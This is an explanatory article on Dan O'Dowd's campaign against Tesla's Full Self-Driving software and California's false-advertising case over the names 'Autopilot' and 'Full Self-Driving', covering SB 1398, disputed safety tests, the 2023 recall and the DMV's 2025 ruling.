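# Dan O'Dowd and California's false-advertising case over Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" name

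## Who is Dan O'Dowd, and what is the dispute over Tesla's names?

Dan O'Dowd is a California software executive who has campaigned since January 2022 to get Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) off public roads. He runs Green Hills Software, which makes operating systems for aircraft, weapons and cars, and in 2021 he founded an advocacy group, the Dawn Project. He also backed California's efforts in a dispute with Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", which Tesla used to sell driver-assistance features that require the driver to watch the road the whole time. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising, and the legislature passed a law on such names (SB 1398). In December 2025, the DMV found that Tesla had violated state law.

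### What Autopilot and Full Self-Driving do

Autopilot, the simpler system, keeps the car's speed and steers within a lane. Tesla built it into every car from April 2019 to January 2026 and no longer offers it. FSD is more capable and works on city streets as well as highways. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla's support page for owners, describes a car that changes lanes, makes left and right turns, negotiates roundabouts and parks itself. Tesla charged $15,000 for FSD in late 2022 and now rents it to American owners for $99 a month.

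On the same page, Tesla tells owners that none of this makes the car fully autonomous or replaces them as the driver, and that they remain responsible for its speed and control whether FSD is on or off. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, part of the owner's manual, Tesla warns that drivers must give the road their full attention and be ready to step in at any moment. It lists construction zones and complex intersections among the places where they may need to do so.

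Engineers classify driving automation on a scale drawn up by the professional association SAE International. *SB 1315* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of a bill on driving software, describes the levels. At Level 0 the human does everything. At Level 1 the car can help with steering or speed, but not both. At Level 2 the car can handle both at once in some circumstances, while the human monitors the road at all times and does the rest of the driving. At Level 3 the car does all of the driving in some circumstances, and the human may look away until the car signals that it needs help. At Level 4 the car needs no human attention in those circumstances, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. Autopilot and FSD are both Level 2, and California law counts only Levels 3, 4 and 5 as autonomous vehicles.

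The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 depends on who has to watch the road, not on how much the car steers. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes people who hardly drive by hand any more, but who are still legally the drivers on all of those trips.

One of Tesla's advertisements shows the gap between what FSD does and what the driver must still do. The video, posted in July 2026, features Lois, a 93-year-old from San Diego, whose red Tesla takes her to see her family and run errands with FSD switched on. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) compares the video with Tesla's conditions of use. If the car stopped itself at a red light, Lois wouldn't need to touch the controls, but Tesla's conditions would still require her to see the light, check that the car was braking, and brake if it wasn't. Viewers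 can't tell from the video whether she is doing this.

The driver's supervision matters when the software makes a mistake. In 2025, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Teslas that ran red lights or drove against traffic with FSD engaged. The investigation began with six reports of crashes at intersections, four of which involved injuries. NHTSA is examining, among other things, whether the drivers had enough time to respond. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, relayed a driver's August 2026 report that FSD had failed to stop at an active railroad crossing and nearly drove into a train. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer and so not a neutral party, told Osmonbekov that the older people who would gain most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise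 one.

Younger people find it hard too. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation describes how Google let employees commute in its prototypes in 2012, told them to pay attention 100% of the time, and filmed some of them turning right round in their seats to look for a phone charger. In a Virginia Tech study, twelve people drove on a test track in cars that handled steering and braking, and they looked away from the road for about a third of a three-hour trip. The researchers had supplied food, reading matter and films, so that figure can't be applied to ordinary commuting. Still, the study suggests that people quickly stop supervising a machine that seems to be working well, and calling the machine self-driving is unlikely to help.

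### O'Dowd's campaign

O'Dowd graduated from Caltech in 1976 and went to work on development tools for early microprocessors. According to Green Hills Software, he joined National Semiconductor in 1978 to design the architecture of a 32-bit chip, then founded Green Hills in 1982 and has run it ever since. The company specialises in embedded software, the code inside machines such as aircraft and medical devices, where a software failure can kill someone. His official biography credits him with secure operating systems for the Boeing 787, the F-35 fighter and NASA's Orion spacecraft. It also calls him "the world's leading expert in creating software that never fails and can't be hacked", which is his own description. In *What I do is make computers safe for humanity*, Caltech honours him for fail-safe software in several fields, including self-driving cars.

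The Dawn Project grew out of that work. According to TechSpot (2022), it launched in 2021 and aims to replace the software in critical computer-controlled systems with software that never fails and can't be hacked. FSD was its first target. On 16 January 2022, O'Dowd took out a full-page ad in the *New York Times* under the headline "Don't be a Tesla Crash Test Dummy". He called FSD "the worst software ever sold by a Fortune 500 company" and claimed that millions of people would die every day if it were fully driving every car (SFist, 2022).

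O'Dowd paid for the New York Times ad himself and took its figures from videos that Tesla owners had posted online. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk 'trash'-talks software CEO's Full Self-Driving slam*, his review found a "critical driving error" every eight minutes and an error likely to cause a collision every 36 minutes. He offered $10,000 to anyone who could name another commercial product from a Fortune 500 company that had a critical malfunction every eight minutes. Mihalascu (2022), in *NYT Ad Claims FSD Beta Would Kill Millions*, objected that O'Dowd had cherry-picked the videos instead of testing the software, and had left out the word "Beta", Tesla's label at the time for an unfinished version.

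The first objection is serious, since people don't post a random sample of their driving. But the "millions" figure has a bigger limitation. It assumes that FSD drives every car with nobody to correct it, and Tesla was not selling that. The figure is close to worthless as an estimate of the danger from FSD in actual use, with a driver at the wheel. It works better as a measure of how far the software was from doing what its name describes.

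Later in 2022, O'Dowd ran for the US Senate in California with FSD as his single issue. Electrek's *Tesla sends cease and desist to billionaire running smear campaign* says he spent several million dollars on advertisements and suggests that he was using the legal protection given to political ads. He lost, with barely 1% of the vote by Tesla's account, and continued his campaign against FSD through the Dawn Project. At the end of 2022, he predicted in Pacific Coast Business Times' *O'Dowd's fight against Tesla, Musk continues* that drivers would see how bad FSD was and stop buying it, or that the government would step in if it proved dangerous enough.

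O'Dowd does not oppose self-driving cars, or even Teslas. In TechFinitive's *Meet Dan O'Dowd, Elon Musk's least favourite billionaire*, he said his family owns nine Teslas, "just not using FSD". In the same interview he cited Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, as proof that cars can drive themselves. He praised its overlapping sensors and its long testing with professional drivers, and said independent analysis showed that it cut accidents by 80%. He thinks Tesla's current team will never build a car that can drive itself.

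### Two claims, and why they come apart

O'Dowd says that the FSD software is unsafe and that its name misleads buyers. The two claims have to be judged on different evidence.

The evidence on FSD's safety comes from crashes and road tests. Tesla states that cars with FSD engaged have seven times fewer major and minor collisions. O'Dowd told TechFinitive that it is "absolutely not true" that FSD is safer than a human, and that it had failed a California driving test four times in his group's attempts. Regulators have given him some support. Tesla recalled cars with FSD in February 2023 after a government agency found that the software raised the risk of a collision, and Hetzner (2023) reported that O'Dowd declared a partial victory. The NHTSA's red-light investigation is also relevant to FSD's safety.

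The claim about the name depends on what a buyer would take "Full Self-Driving" to mean and whether the car does it, not on crash rates. Tesla itself answers the second question, since it tells every owner that the car is not autonomous. California's case also relied on wording rather than crash rates. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* describes a case about product labels and website wording, set against the fact that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles.

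Tesla's sevenfold figure is for cars with a supervising driver. Even if it is correct, a customer who paid for a car that needs no supervision has still not received one. Conversely, a dangerous system could have an accurate name.

Germany has in effect taken this position. In October 2026 its transport ministry called the FSD name misleading because the system does not take over the full driving task. The ministry was also backing Tesla's bid for approval across the European Union. Tesla had offered to change the name, and *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company now sells the package in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" and has changed little else on the web page. In the United States the product is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

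Tesla's best defense of the name is that nobody sees it without qualifications. The company added "Supervised" after California's accusation, and its warnings are blunt. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, quotes the company's statement that Autopilot does not turn a Tesla into a self-driving car and its requirement that drivers agree to keep their hands on the wheel. A buyer who reads all of this knows what he is getting, but some of it appears only on the car's touchscreen, after he has paid.

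If the name persuades drivers to stop watching the road, it makes the car more dangerous, which would support both of O'Dowd's claims. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that Tesla has promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars for 2027. If Tesla delivers it, the name will be accurate for the cars that have it, but it will still have been inaccurate for the cars Tesla sold before then.

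### O'Dowd as a witness

O'Dowd has a commercial interest in the dispute. On 5 January 2022, eleven days before the *New York Times* advertisement, Green Hills Software (2022) announced that its products ran throughout the BMW iX, an electric car that competes with Tesla's Model X. Mihalascu thought this alone discredited the ad. The company also tells car makers in *Green Hills Platforms for Automotive* that "consumer-grade" platforms cannot deliver the safety that automated driving needs, a message very close to the Dawn Project's public one. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded to the ad by calling Green Hills software "a pile of trash" and praising Linux, the free operating system that Tesla adapts for its cars.

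In his defence, O'Dowd told Fox Business that competitors are the best source of information about a product, because they take it apart and the salesman will never tell you what they find. He added that the original Autopilot had used Green Hills software and that he had backed away from the project, a claim the outlet could not confirm. The argument about competitors has some merit because a rival has a motive to find real faults. But he has an equal motive to exaggerate them, so someone else needs to check his evidence. O'Dowd also soon disclosed his connection to Green Hills in a second *New York Times* ad, in November 2022, which Carscoops noted named him as the company's head.

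The most heated dispute over his evidence is about a test in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a child-sized mannequin. The Dawn Project showed the collision in a national television advertisement launched on 9 August 2022, and said FSD was engaged. O'Dowd wrote on Twitter that Teslas would "indiscriminately mow down children". He had overseen the test in person, and told Pacific Coast Business Times that the car hit the mannequin on all four runs without stopping.

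The news site Electrek replied the next day that FSD was never engaged. It later restated its reasons, saying that the ad showed the driver trying and failing to switch FSD on, that a warning on the car's screen was too blurred to read, and that the Dawn Project would not explain the warning. Some Tesla owners suspected that the driver had pressed the accelerator. InsideEVs reported their accusations in *Tesla Demands Removal Of Video Ad Suggesting Its EVs Will Kill Kids* and said it could not tell why the owners' tests and O'Dowd's had different results.

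Tesla's deputy general counsel, Dinna Eskin, wrote to O'Dowd on 11 August. In the letter, *Cease and Desist* (2022), she called the testing "seriously deceptive and likely fraudulent". She demanded that he take down the videos, publish a retraction within 24 hours and disclose who had funded the tests, including any competitor of Tesla. She also cited tests by the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which two 2022 Tesla models avoided child dummies crossing their path.

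O'Dowd refused, and called Musk a "crybaby hiding behind his lawyer's skirt". More usefully, The Dawn Project replied with a sworn statement, quoted in Hetzner's *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* (2022), that the driver had activated FSD "in the manner instructed by the owner's manual". The group also pointed to raw data from the runs. According to the Washington Post's *Tesla demands removal of video of cars hitting child-size mannequins* (2022), that data and other information indicated that FSD was active, and called parts of Electrek's report into question. By December O'Dowd said that nothing had come of the letter. He had meanwhile repeated the tests in Goleta, California, in October, and The Dawn Project (2022) announced that FSD had again run down child-sized mannequins.

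O'Dowd has the stronger case that FSD was on. Tesla's letter had already reduced "never engaged" to not engaged "at times", and Electrek conceded that extra footage showed the system active. A sworn statement from the group that ran the test would not count for much without the data behind it. It is harder to say whether the test was fair. The Insurance Institute is the only disinterested tester involved, but the result Tesla cited was for automatic emergency braking, which is a separate feature from FSD. Still, every Tesla has that braking, and if it stops the car for a dummy in one test, four hits out of four in another need explaining.

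Whether O'Dowd's test was sound matters very little to the naming question. If FSD had been off in every run, he would have lost a piece of evidence for his safety claim and most of his credibility as a tester, but Teslas would still have needed a supervising driver. If the test was sound, it showed a dangerous fault, but not what buyers think the name means. Only one passage in the letter bears on the name. Eskin wrote that FSD reacts to pedestrians "when utilized properly", and complained that the videos showed improper use. Tesla's own instructions say that proper use includes an attentive driver who is ready to take over. Eskin's defence of the software is reasonable enough, but it relies on the need for supervision, which the name leaves out.

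## What did California do in 2022, and what did O'Dowd say about it?

California's dispute with Tesla over these names began before O'Dowd joined it. On 30 May 2018, two consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, asked the DMV to investigate Tesla's marketing of Autopilot. They had made a similar request to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, a week earlier. Neither agency acted, so the groups wrote to the DMV again in July 2019, blaming Tesla's marketing for three deaths (Center for Auto Safety, *Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices in Advertising and Marketing*, 2019).

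The groups relied on a DMV regulation, section 228.28, which bars manufacturers from describing a car as autonomous unless it meets the state's legal definition. They pointed out that Tesla's website had "Full Self-Driving Capability" in large type and the need for supervision in smaller type. Their best evidence was about the name "Autopilot". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had asked more than 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe to do while various Level 2 systems were running. With Autopilot, 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other system. The survey didn't cover FSD, but drivers are unlikely to be more careful with a system whose name suggests it can do more.

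By May 2021 the DMV was reviewing Tesla's advertising. Krisher and Dazio (2021) reported in *California opens probe into whether Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ option is the real deal* that Tesla could lose its manufacturer's licence if it had violated the regulation. Tesla had told the DMV in a letter that FSD was a Level 2 feature. In a commentary, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2021) accepted this classification and called the name "very misleading", since a "full self-driving" car still needed a human driver. It acknowledged that the name honestly described what Tesla hoped to build.

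Lena Gonzalez, the state senator who later wrote SB 1398, first approached the DMV on 7 December 2021, when she wrote to its director about videos in which FSD seemed to make serious errors and only the driver's quick reaction prevented a collision. She said she could not vouch for the videos, and asked whether the software was a danger to the public, but did not ask about its name (Gonzalez, 2021, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Testing*). O'Dowd's first newspaper advertisement appeared almost six weeks later.

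### The DMV's accusations

On 28 July 2022 the DMV filed two accusations against Tesla with the state's Office of Administrative Hearings. An accusation is the document a California agency files to open a case against a licence holder, and Tesla needs DMV licences both to make cars and to sell them in the state. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022), the department accused Tesla of making statements that were "untrue or misleading, and not based on facts".

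*Tesla Falsely Advertises Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Tech* (Stumpf, 2022) lists four pieces of evidence in the complaint. Two are the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and two are passages from Tesla's website. In one passage, Tesla described a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In the other, it told customers that all they would need to do was "get in and tell your car where to go". Both passages partly described a car Tesla intended to build, but the DMV said Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements ran, and still could not.

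The DMV also addressed two defenses Tesla might raise. It argued that the product names, together with the descriptions, were claims about what the car would do, not just brand labels. It also argued that Tesla's disclaimer that the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous" contradicted the original claim without curing it. Much of the case depends on this second argument, because Tesla had always disclosed the need for supervision to anyone who read far enough.

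The legal basis for the DMV's charges was broader than the regulation the consumer groups had cited. The DMV's wording is close to California's general false-advertising law, which bars statements that a seller knows or should know are untrue or misleading. The charges did not rely on SB 1398, because it had not yet passed.

The DMV could suspend or revoke Tesla's licences, and KSL's *California regulator claims Tesla falsely advertised Autopilot, Full Self-Driving* adds that it could seek restitution for drivers. But a spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that if the department won, it would ask that Tesla be required to explain the features better to customers and warn them about the limits. In another statement, which Stumpf quotes, the department went a little further and asked for "more accurate terms and descriptions". That sounds like a demand for new names, though the department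 would not discuss whether Tesla would have to give up the old ones. It did not propose removing the software from anyone's car.

The DMV then spent another year on research before it asked for a hearing date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), and Tesla argued that the department had implicitly approved the names by not acting against them for so long.

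### SB 1398

By then the legislature was well ahead with its own law, SB 1398, which Gonzalez had introduced on 18 February 2022. Her first version covered a wide range of driver aids, including blind-spot monitors and automatic emergency braking, but by June she had narrowed it to Level 2 systems. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1398* (2022), the Senate passed the bill 31 to 0 in May, the Assembly passed it 70 to 0 in August, and the Senate approved the final version 39 to 0 a week later. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2023, according to Foley & Lardner's *New California Law Regulating Semiautonomous Vehicles Effective on January 1, 2023*.

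The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1398* (2022) added section 24011.5 to the state's Vehicle Code. Under the bill's first part, anyone who sells a new passenger car with a Level 2 feature must give the buyer a separate notice that names the feature and clearly describes its functions and limitations. The same applies when a company adds such a feature through a software update. This matters for Tesla, which can send new software to a car long after selling it.

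The second part contains the naming ban. A maker or dealer may not name a Level 2 feature, or describe it in marketing materials, in language that "implies or would otherwise lead a reasonable person to believe" that the car can function as an autonomous vehicle. They also may not use language that promises any other function the feature lacks. The "reasonable person" is an ordinary, sensible buyer, and the test is what that buyer would conclude from the words. Neither the company's intentions nor an engineer's understanding determines the answer. The DMV doesn't have to show that the feature is unsafe.

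Breaking the naming ban counts as misleading advertising under section 11713 of the same code, which leaves enforcement to the DMV. Failing to give the notice is an infraction, a minor offence. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1398* (2022) noted that the bill gave consumers no explicit right to enforce it. Gonzalez agreed to add a clause preserving other legal claims, so a buyer who feels cheated can still sue Tesla, but only under another law.

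The DMV already had a regulation against calling cars autonomous when they weren't. In a March 2022 fact sheet for the bill, California Senate's *SB 1398*, Gonzalez's staff gave one reason for a new law, writing that the DMV regulated only Level 3 systems and above, not Level 2 cars or the way companies described them. The Consumer Federation of California, which supported the bill, also saw a gap in the rules.

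The Los Angeles Times' *Bill targeting Tesla’s ‘self-driving’ claims passes California Legislature* says more bluntly that the DMV had the rule and had never enforced it. Gonzalez told the paper that the department's slowness puzzled her and her colleagues. She asked whether the state would wait until somebody else died, and said that other car makers were describing their systems properly and the problem was "just Tesla".

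Tesla, too, thought the existing rules were enough, and it argued against the bill on that basis. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1398* (2022), the company called the bill "a vague solution to an undefined problem" and pointed to the DMV's "broad authority over advertising statements". It cited section 228.28, the regulation that the consumer groups had accused it of breaking. The DMV filed its accusations about five weeks after the committee's hearing.

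The Los Angeles Times has the better explanation. If the DMV had lacked power over Level 2 advertising, it could not have brought its case before the bill became law. The newspaper also suggests that the department acted because it could see the bill was going to pass. The timing fits, although the DMV had already been reviewing Tesla's advertising for 14 months and may have been nearly ready anyway.

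A company could still argue that section 228.28 covers how it describes a car but not what it names an optional feature. SB 1398 rules out that argument by addressing names directly. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the Los Angeles Times that California already prohibited this kind of misleading marketing, but that the bill would give an agency or a judge solid evidence of what the legislature wanted.

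### What O'Dowd said at the time

In April 2022, the Senate Judiciary Committee named O'Dowd's company, Green Hills Software, as one of four supporters, along with two motoring clubs and the Consumer Federation. It didn't list the Dawn Project. Gonzalez's fact sheet of 16 March had listed no supporters, so Green Hills must have been among the first to sign up. The committee quoted the reasons the other three gave, but nothing from Green Hills, which sells software to Tesla's competitors. In June, the Assembly committee listed neither Green Hills nor the Dawn Project. This doesn't show that the company had changed its mind, since it may not have written a second time.

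O'Dowd seems to have made no public comment on the accusations or the bill in 2022, although he was running for the Senate that spring on the single issue of FSD. ITPro's *Tech CEO Dan O’Dowd calls out Elon Musk’s “false promises”* describes a campaign advertisement about Musk's claims for the technology, which was as close as he came to the state's complaint about marketing. He called for action on the cars rather than their marketing, saying in KTVU's *California Senate candidate's ad takes aim at Tesla's self-driving technology* that nobody could really be safe until the cars were off the road.

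The accusations became public on 5 August 2022, four days before the Dawn Project launched its television advertisement with the child-sized mannequin. O'Dowd spent the month arguing with Tesla about whether FSD had been switched on, and did not cite the accusations as evidence that a state agency also thought Tesla was misleading people. Tesla's letter to him was also about his safety tests and did not mention the DMV's case. O'Dowd probably stayed silent because the accusations and the bill both concerned what Tesla told its customers, whereas he wanted the software gone.

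### The Super Bowl advertisement and the recall

O'Dowd criticized Tesla's marketing more openly in the Dawn Project's next big advertisement, shown during the Super Bowl on 12 February 2023. The 30-second film shows a Tesla hitting child-sized mannequins and strollers, passing a stopped school bus and driving past "Do Not Enter" signs. The narrator accuses Tesla of "deceptive marketing and woefully inept engineering" (Autoblog, 2023).

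A national Super Bowl spot cost $6 million to $7 million that year, but O'Dowd bought time only in selected cities. The Dawn Project said it paid $598,000, according to CBS News' *One Super Bowl ad accused Tesla of putting children at risk*. It chose Washington and several state capitals, including Sacramento, so that politicians and regulators would see the ad. The group also urged both NHTSA and the DMV to "immediately turn off" FSD until Tesla had fixed the defects, InsideEVs' *Dan O'Dowd Pays For Super Bowl Ad Directed Against Tesla's FSD Beta* reported. That request went much further than anything in the DMV's own case.

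Musk's response to the advertisement is more relevant to the naming dispute than the advertisement itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California billionaire ramps up attack on Elon Musk’s Tesla* (2023), he wrote that it would increase public awareness "that a Tesla can drive itself (supervised for now)". He was welcoming, with a qualification, the spread of an impression that the DMV had accused Tesla seven months earlier of giving people.

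Three days after the broadcast, Tesla filed a recall covering 362,758 cars with FSD. O'Dowd quickly claimed credit, saying "We have achieved our goal" in a statement quoted by Hetzner (2023) in *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech*, but he called the remedy, a software update sent to the cars, "woefully inadequate". In March, he wrote in *Recall of self-driving Tesla cars doesn’t go far enough*, a commentary for the California news site CalMatters, that NHTSA had negotiated the recall only after the Dawn Project's advertisement criticised the agency's inaction.

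The dates show that he was wrong. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), which the company filed with NHTSA, the agency asked for a recall on 25 January, 18 days before the Super Bowl. The two sides met "numerous times" in the following days, and on 7 February, five days before the advertisement ran, Tesla decided to go ahead with the recall. This chronology is Tesla's own account, but the company submitted it to the agency that had taken part in those meetings and would have noticed a false date.

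O'Dowd's mistake is understandable, since the public saw the advertisement on a Sunday and heard about the recall later that week. But NHTSA told autoevolution that the recall came out of an engineering analysis opened in June 2022, which had grown from an August 2021 inquiry into Teslas that hit emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. That inquiry began five months before O'Dowd's first advertisement. Although he made a different claim, his earlier campaigning may have added to the pressure on the agency.

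He also said that Tesla had "finally acknowledged" the flaws his tests had found, but it had not. It wrote in the recall report that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars "out of an abundance of caution". The report covers four situations: driving through an intersection on a yellow light that has been showing for some time, stopping too briefly at a stop sign, adjusting poorly to changes in the speed limit, and going straight on from a turn-only lane. These are real faults, but none involves failing to see a child, a stroller or a school bus, which is what the advertisement showed.

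### O'Dowd's reading of the law

O'Dowd also gave his opinion of SB 1398 in the CalMatters commentary. His main complaint was that the federal regulator was handling Tesla "with kid gloves", and he wanted California to do what the regulator had not. He wrote that the state had already "helped lead the way toward holding Tesla accountable" by passing Gonzalez's bill, and that the new law "essentially bans Tesla from advertising its vehicles as Full Self-Driving". He cited a recent shareholder lawsuit over Tesla's claims as further progress. He objected that Tesla had given unfinished software to hundreds of thousands of drivers while other companies tested theirs responsibly, and he called on California to keep FSD off the road "unless and until it is proven safe".

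The law doesn't mention Tesla or list any forbidden names, so it doesn't explicitly ban "Full Self-Driving". O'Dowd's reading is a fair prediction of how a judge would apply the law, but someone still has to decide that the name would lead a reasonable person to think the car was autonomous. No California judge had done so by March 2023, and Tesla was still selling the package under that name more than two months after the law took effect.

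The case for his reading is still strong. Tesla classes FSD as Level 2, so the law applies to it, and it is hard to think of a plainer term for "autonomous vehicle" than "full self-driving". In a 2018 survey that the motoring clubs cited to the legislature, 40% of Americans expected systems with much vaguer names, such as Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist, to drive the car by themselves. The legislature also banned misleading names and misleading descriptions separately, which suggests that an accurate description does not excuse a misleading name. That would weaken the argument Tesla could make that a reasonable person also reads its disclaimers.

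The law gives much less support to O'Dowd's request that California take the software off the road. SB 1398 covers how companies describe the technology, not how safe it is, and Tesla could comply without changing the software by choosing another name and giving each buyer a clear notice. Even the harshest penalty in the DMV's case, the loss of Tesla's licences, would stop the company from making and selling cars in California but would not remove FSD from cars Californians already owned. To do what O'Dowd wanted, the state would have had to find that the software was unsafe, which the DMV had not alleged.

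## How was the DMV's case decided, and where does it stand?

The DMV won. On 16 December 2025 it adopted a judge's findings that Tesla had misled buyers with both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and told the company to fix its marketing by a deadline or stop selling cars in California for 30 days. Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state and kept its licences, but it has asked a court to overturn the decision.

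### From the accusations to the hearing

The California DMV seems to have given the wrong date for the start of the case. When it announced the decision, it wrote that it had filed its accusations in November 2023, more than a year after newspapers reported them. It filed an amended version that month, and Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* gives the case's formal title, which refers to a "First Amended Accusation". The DMV mailed the original, *Accusation* (2022), to Tesla on 28 July 2022. The copy that deals with Tesla's dealer licence has the same case number and central charge as the 2025 decision.

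Tesla answered the amended accusation in late 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016, and had never told the company that either might be a problem. Tesla said it had relied on this "implicit approval". It also argued that the state's advertising rules for autonomous vehicles violated its First Amendment right to free speech.

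Tesla had some reason to complain about the delay, since the DMV had done nothing for years after consumer groups complained in 2018. But the rules exist to protect buyers, who weren't responsible for the DMV's inaction. The delay would also be a better argument against a fine for old advertisements than against a demand to change future ones, which is mostly what the DMV wanted.

Tesla's free-speech defence claimed protection only for speech that was "truthful and nonmisleading", and the US Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The defence could therefore succeed only if the names were not misleading, in which case Tesla would hardly need it. In March 2024 the state replied that Tesla could not challenge the case as unconstitutional (Brice, 2024, *Tesla's free-speech defense challenged by California DMV in false-advertising case*).

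Tesla next tried to end the case before the DMV could present any evidence. At a hearing on 7 June 2024, its lawyers pointed to the company's many disclosures that drivers must supervise the features. They also argued that "capability" described what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, rather than what they could already do. Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge, rejected Tesla's request three days later. In her order, quoted in Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), she wrote that Tesla had not shown that the DMV "necessarily will be unable to present any relevant evidence". The DMV could meet this standard easily, so the ruling did not indicate whether it would win the case.

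The full hearing was due later in 2024 but took place in Oakland from 21 to 25 July 2025. Matthew Benedetto, one of Tesla's lawyers, told the hearing that cars with Full Self-Driving capabilities could not currently drive themselves, according to Webull. Both sides agreed on this, so the dispute was about what Tesla's words would lead a buyer to think.

Cox completed her proposed decision on 20 November 2025. Mui and Nieves (2025), in *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales*, noted that it did not become public until the DMV issued its own decision on 16 December. In a California case like this, an administrative law judge proposes an outcome and the agency makes the final decision. The DMV therefore both accused Tesla and ruled against it, although it relied on findings by a judge from a separate state office. It accepted all of Cox's findings on the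 violations but softened the penalty she had proposed.

### How the judge read each name

Cox did not think "Autopilot" was "unambiguously false". Tesla had long maintained that the word refers to the systems in aircraft, which do much of the work but still need a pilot. That is a fair description of aircraft autopilots, which may explain her view. But she found that a reasonable person could also take the name to mean that the car did not need the driver's constant, undivided attention. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes her as placing the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead customers while keeping some deniability about the meaning. On this reasoning, an innocent meaning doesn't protect an advertiser if buyers are likely to take the words in the misleading sense.

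A survey of drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports Cox's view of how people understand the word. Cox herself had surveys in which people who had seen Tesla's marketing said whether they thought the car would drive itself.

She was harsher about "Full Self-Driving", calling the name "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take it literally. Advertising law does allow boasts that nobody would believe, such as a coffee shop's claim to serve the best coffee in the world. But a buyer could reasonably believe Tesla's claim, because "full self-driving" describes a specific function, customers paid extra for it, and Musk had spent years predicting that the cars would soon live up to the name.

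Tesla also argued that the name described what its cars would do in the future. The word "Capability" gave this some support, since a car might have all the equipment it needs and be waiting only for better software. Cox rejected the argument because of the rest of Tesla's advertising. Tesla wrote on its website that the system "is designed" to make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat, and suggested that only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy. Both statements are in the present tense, so a customer who read them would think that the technology was finished and lacked only regulatory approval.

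The name may have been wrong for many buyers, even as a promise about the future. According to Electrek, around 4 million Teslas lack the hardware the company said they had.

### Which laws Tesla broke

The 2022 accusation against the dealer licence relies mainly on Vehicle Code section 11713(a), which prohibits untrue or misleading statements in car advertisements. It also cites a DMV regulation against advertising claims that are not based on facts, and a Civil Code section that makes it deceptive to say a product has characteristics it lacks. Vehicle Code section 11705 allows the department to suspend or revoke a dealer's licence for such violations.

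SB 1398 was probably not among the grounds for the decision. It took effect in 2023, and Transport Topics describes the charges as covering statements from 2021 and 2022. The DMV referred only to "state law" when it announced the decision.

O'Dowd wrote in 2023 that SB 1398 bans the name "Full Self-Driving". The case has probably not settled that question, but it makes his reading more likely to succeed. The DMV would enforce the naming ban through section 11713, which it has now used successfully against Tesla, and Cox judged "Autopilot" by the same "reasonable person" test that the ban uses.

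### Disclaimers and missing customers

Tesla's main factual defence was its disclaimers. Its lawyer told Cox that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that the cars need supervision and are not autonomous, and Tesla accused the DMV of taking its marketing out of context. The department had anticipated this defence in its 2022 accusation, and Cox found both names misleading despite the disclaimers. That seems right for "Full Self-Driving Capability", because the disclaimer withdrew everything the name promised. The case is closer for "Autopilot", because the name is ambiguous and a clear explanation can resolve the ambiguity if the buyer sees it in time.

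After the decision, Tesla objected that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports that a spokesperson declined to elaborate when reporters asked how Tesla knew this. Customers had complained elsewhere, and several had sued Tesla over what they paid for FSD. Even if no customer complained to the DMV, Cox had already concluded that the DMV doesn't need evidence that anyone in particular was deceived or injured, because it may "act affirmatively to prevent deceptive advertising", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *'Misrepresentations to the public'*.

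The lack of evidence about individual buyers did help Tesla avoid restitution. The DMV had asked that Tesla repay people who had lost money, where the law allowed it. Cox refused because the case had not established a measurable financial loss and calculating one would be impractical.

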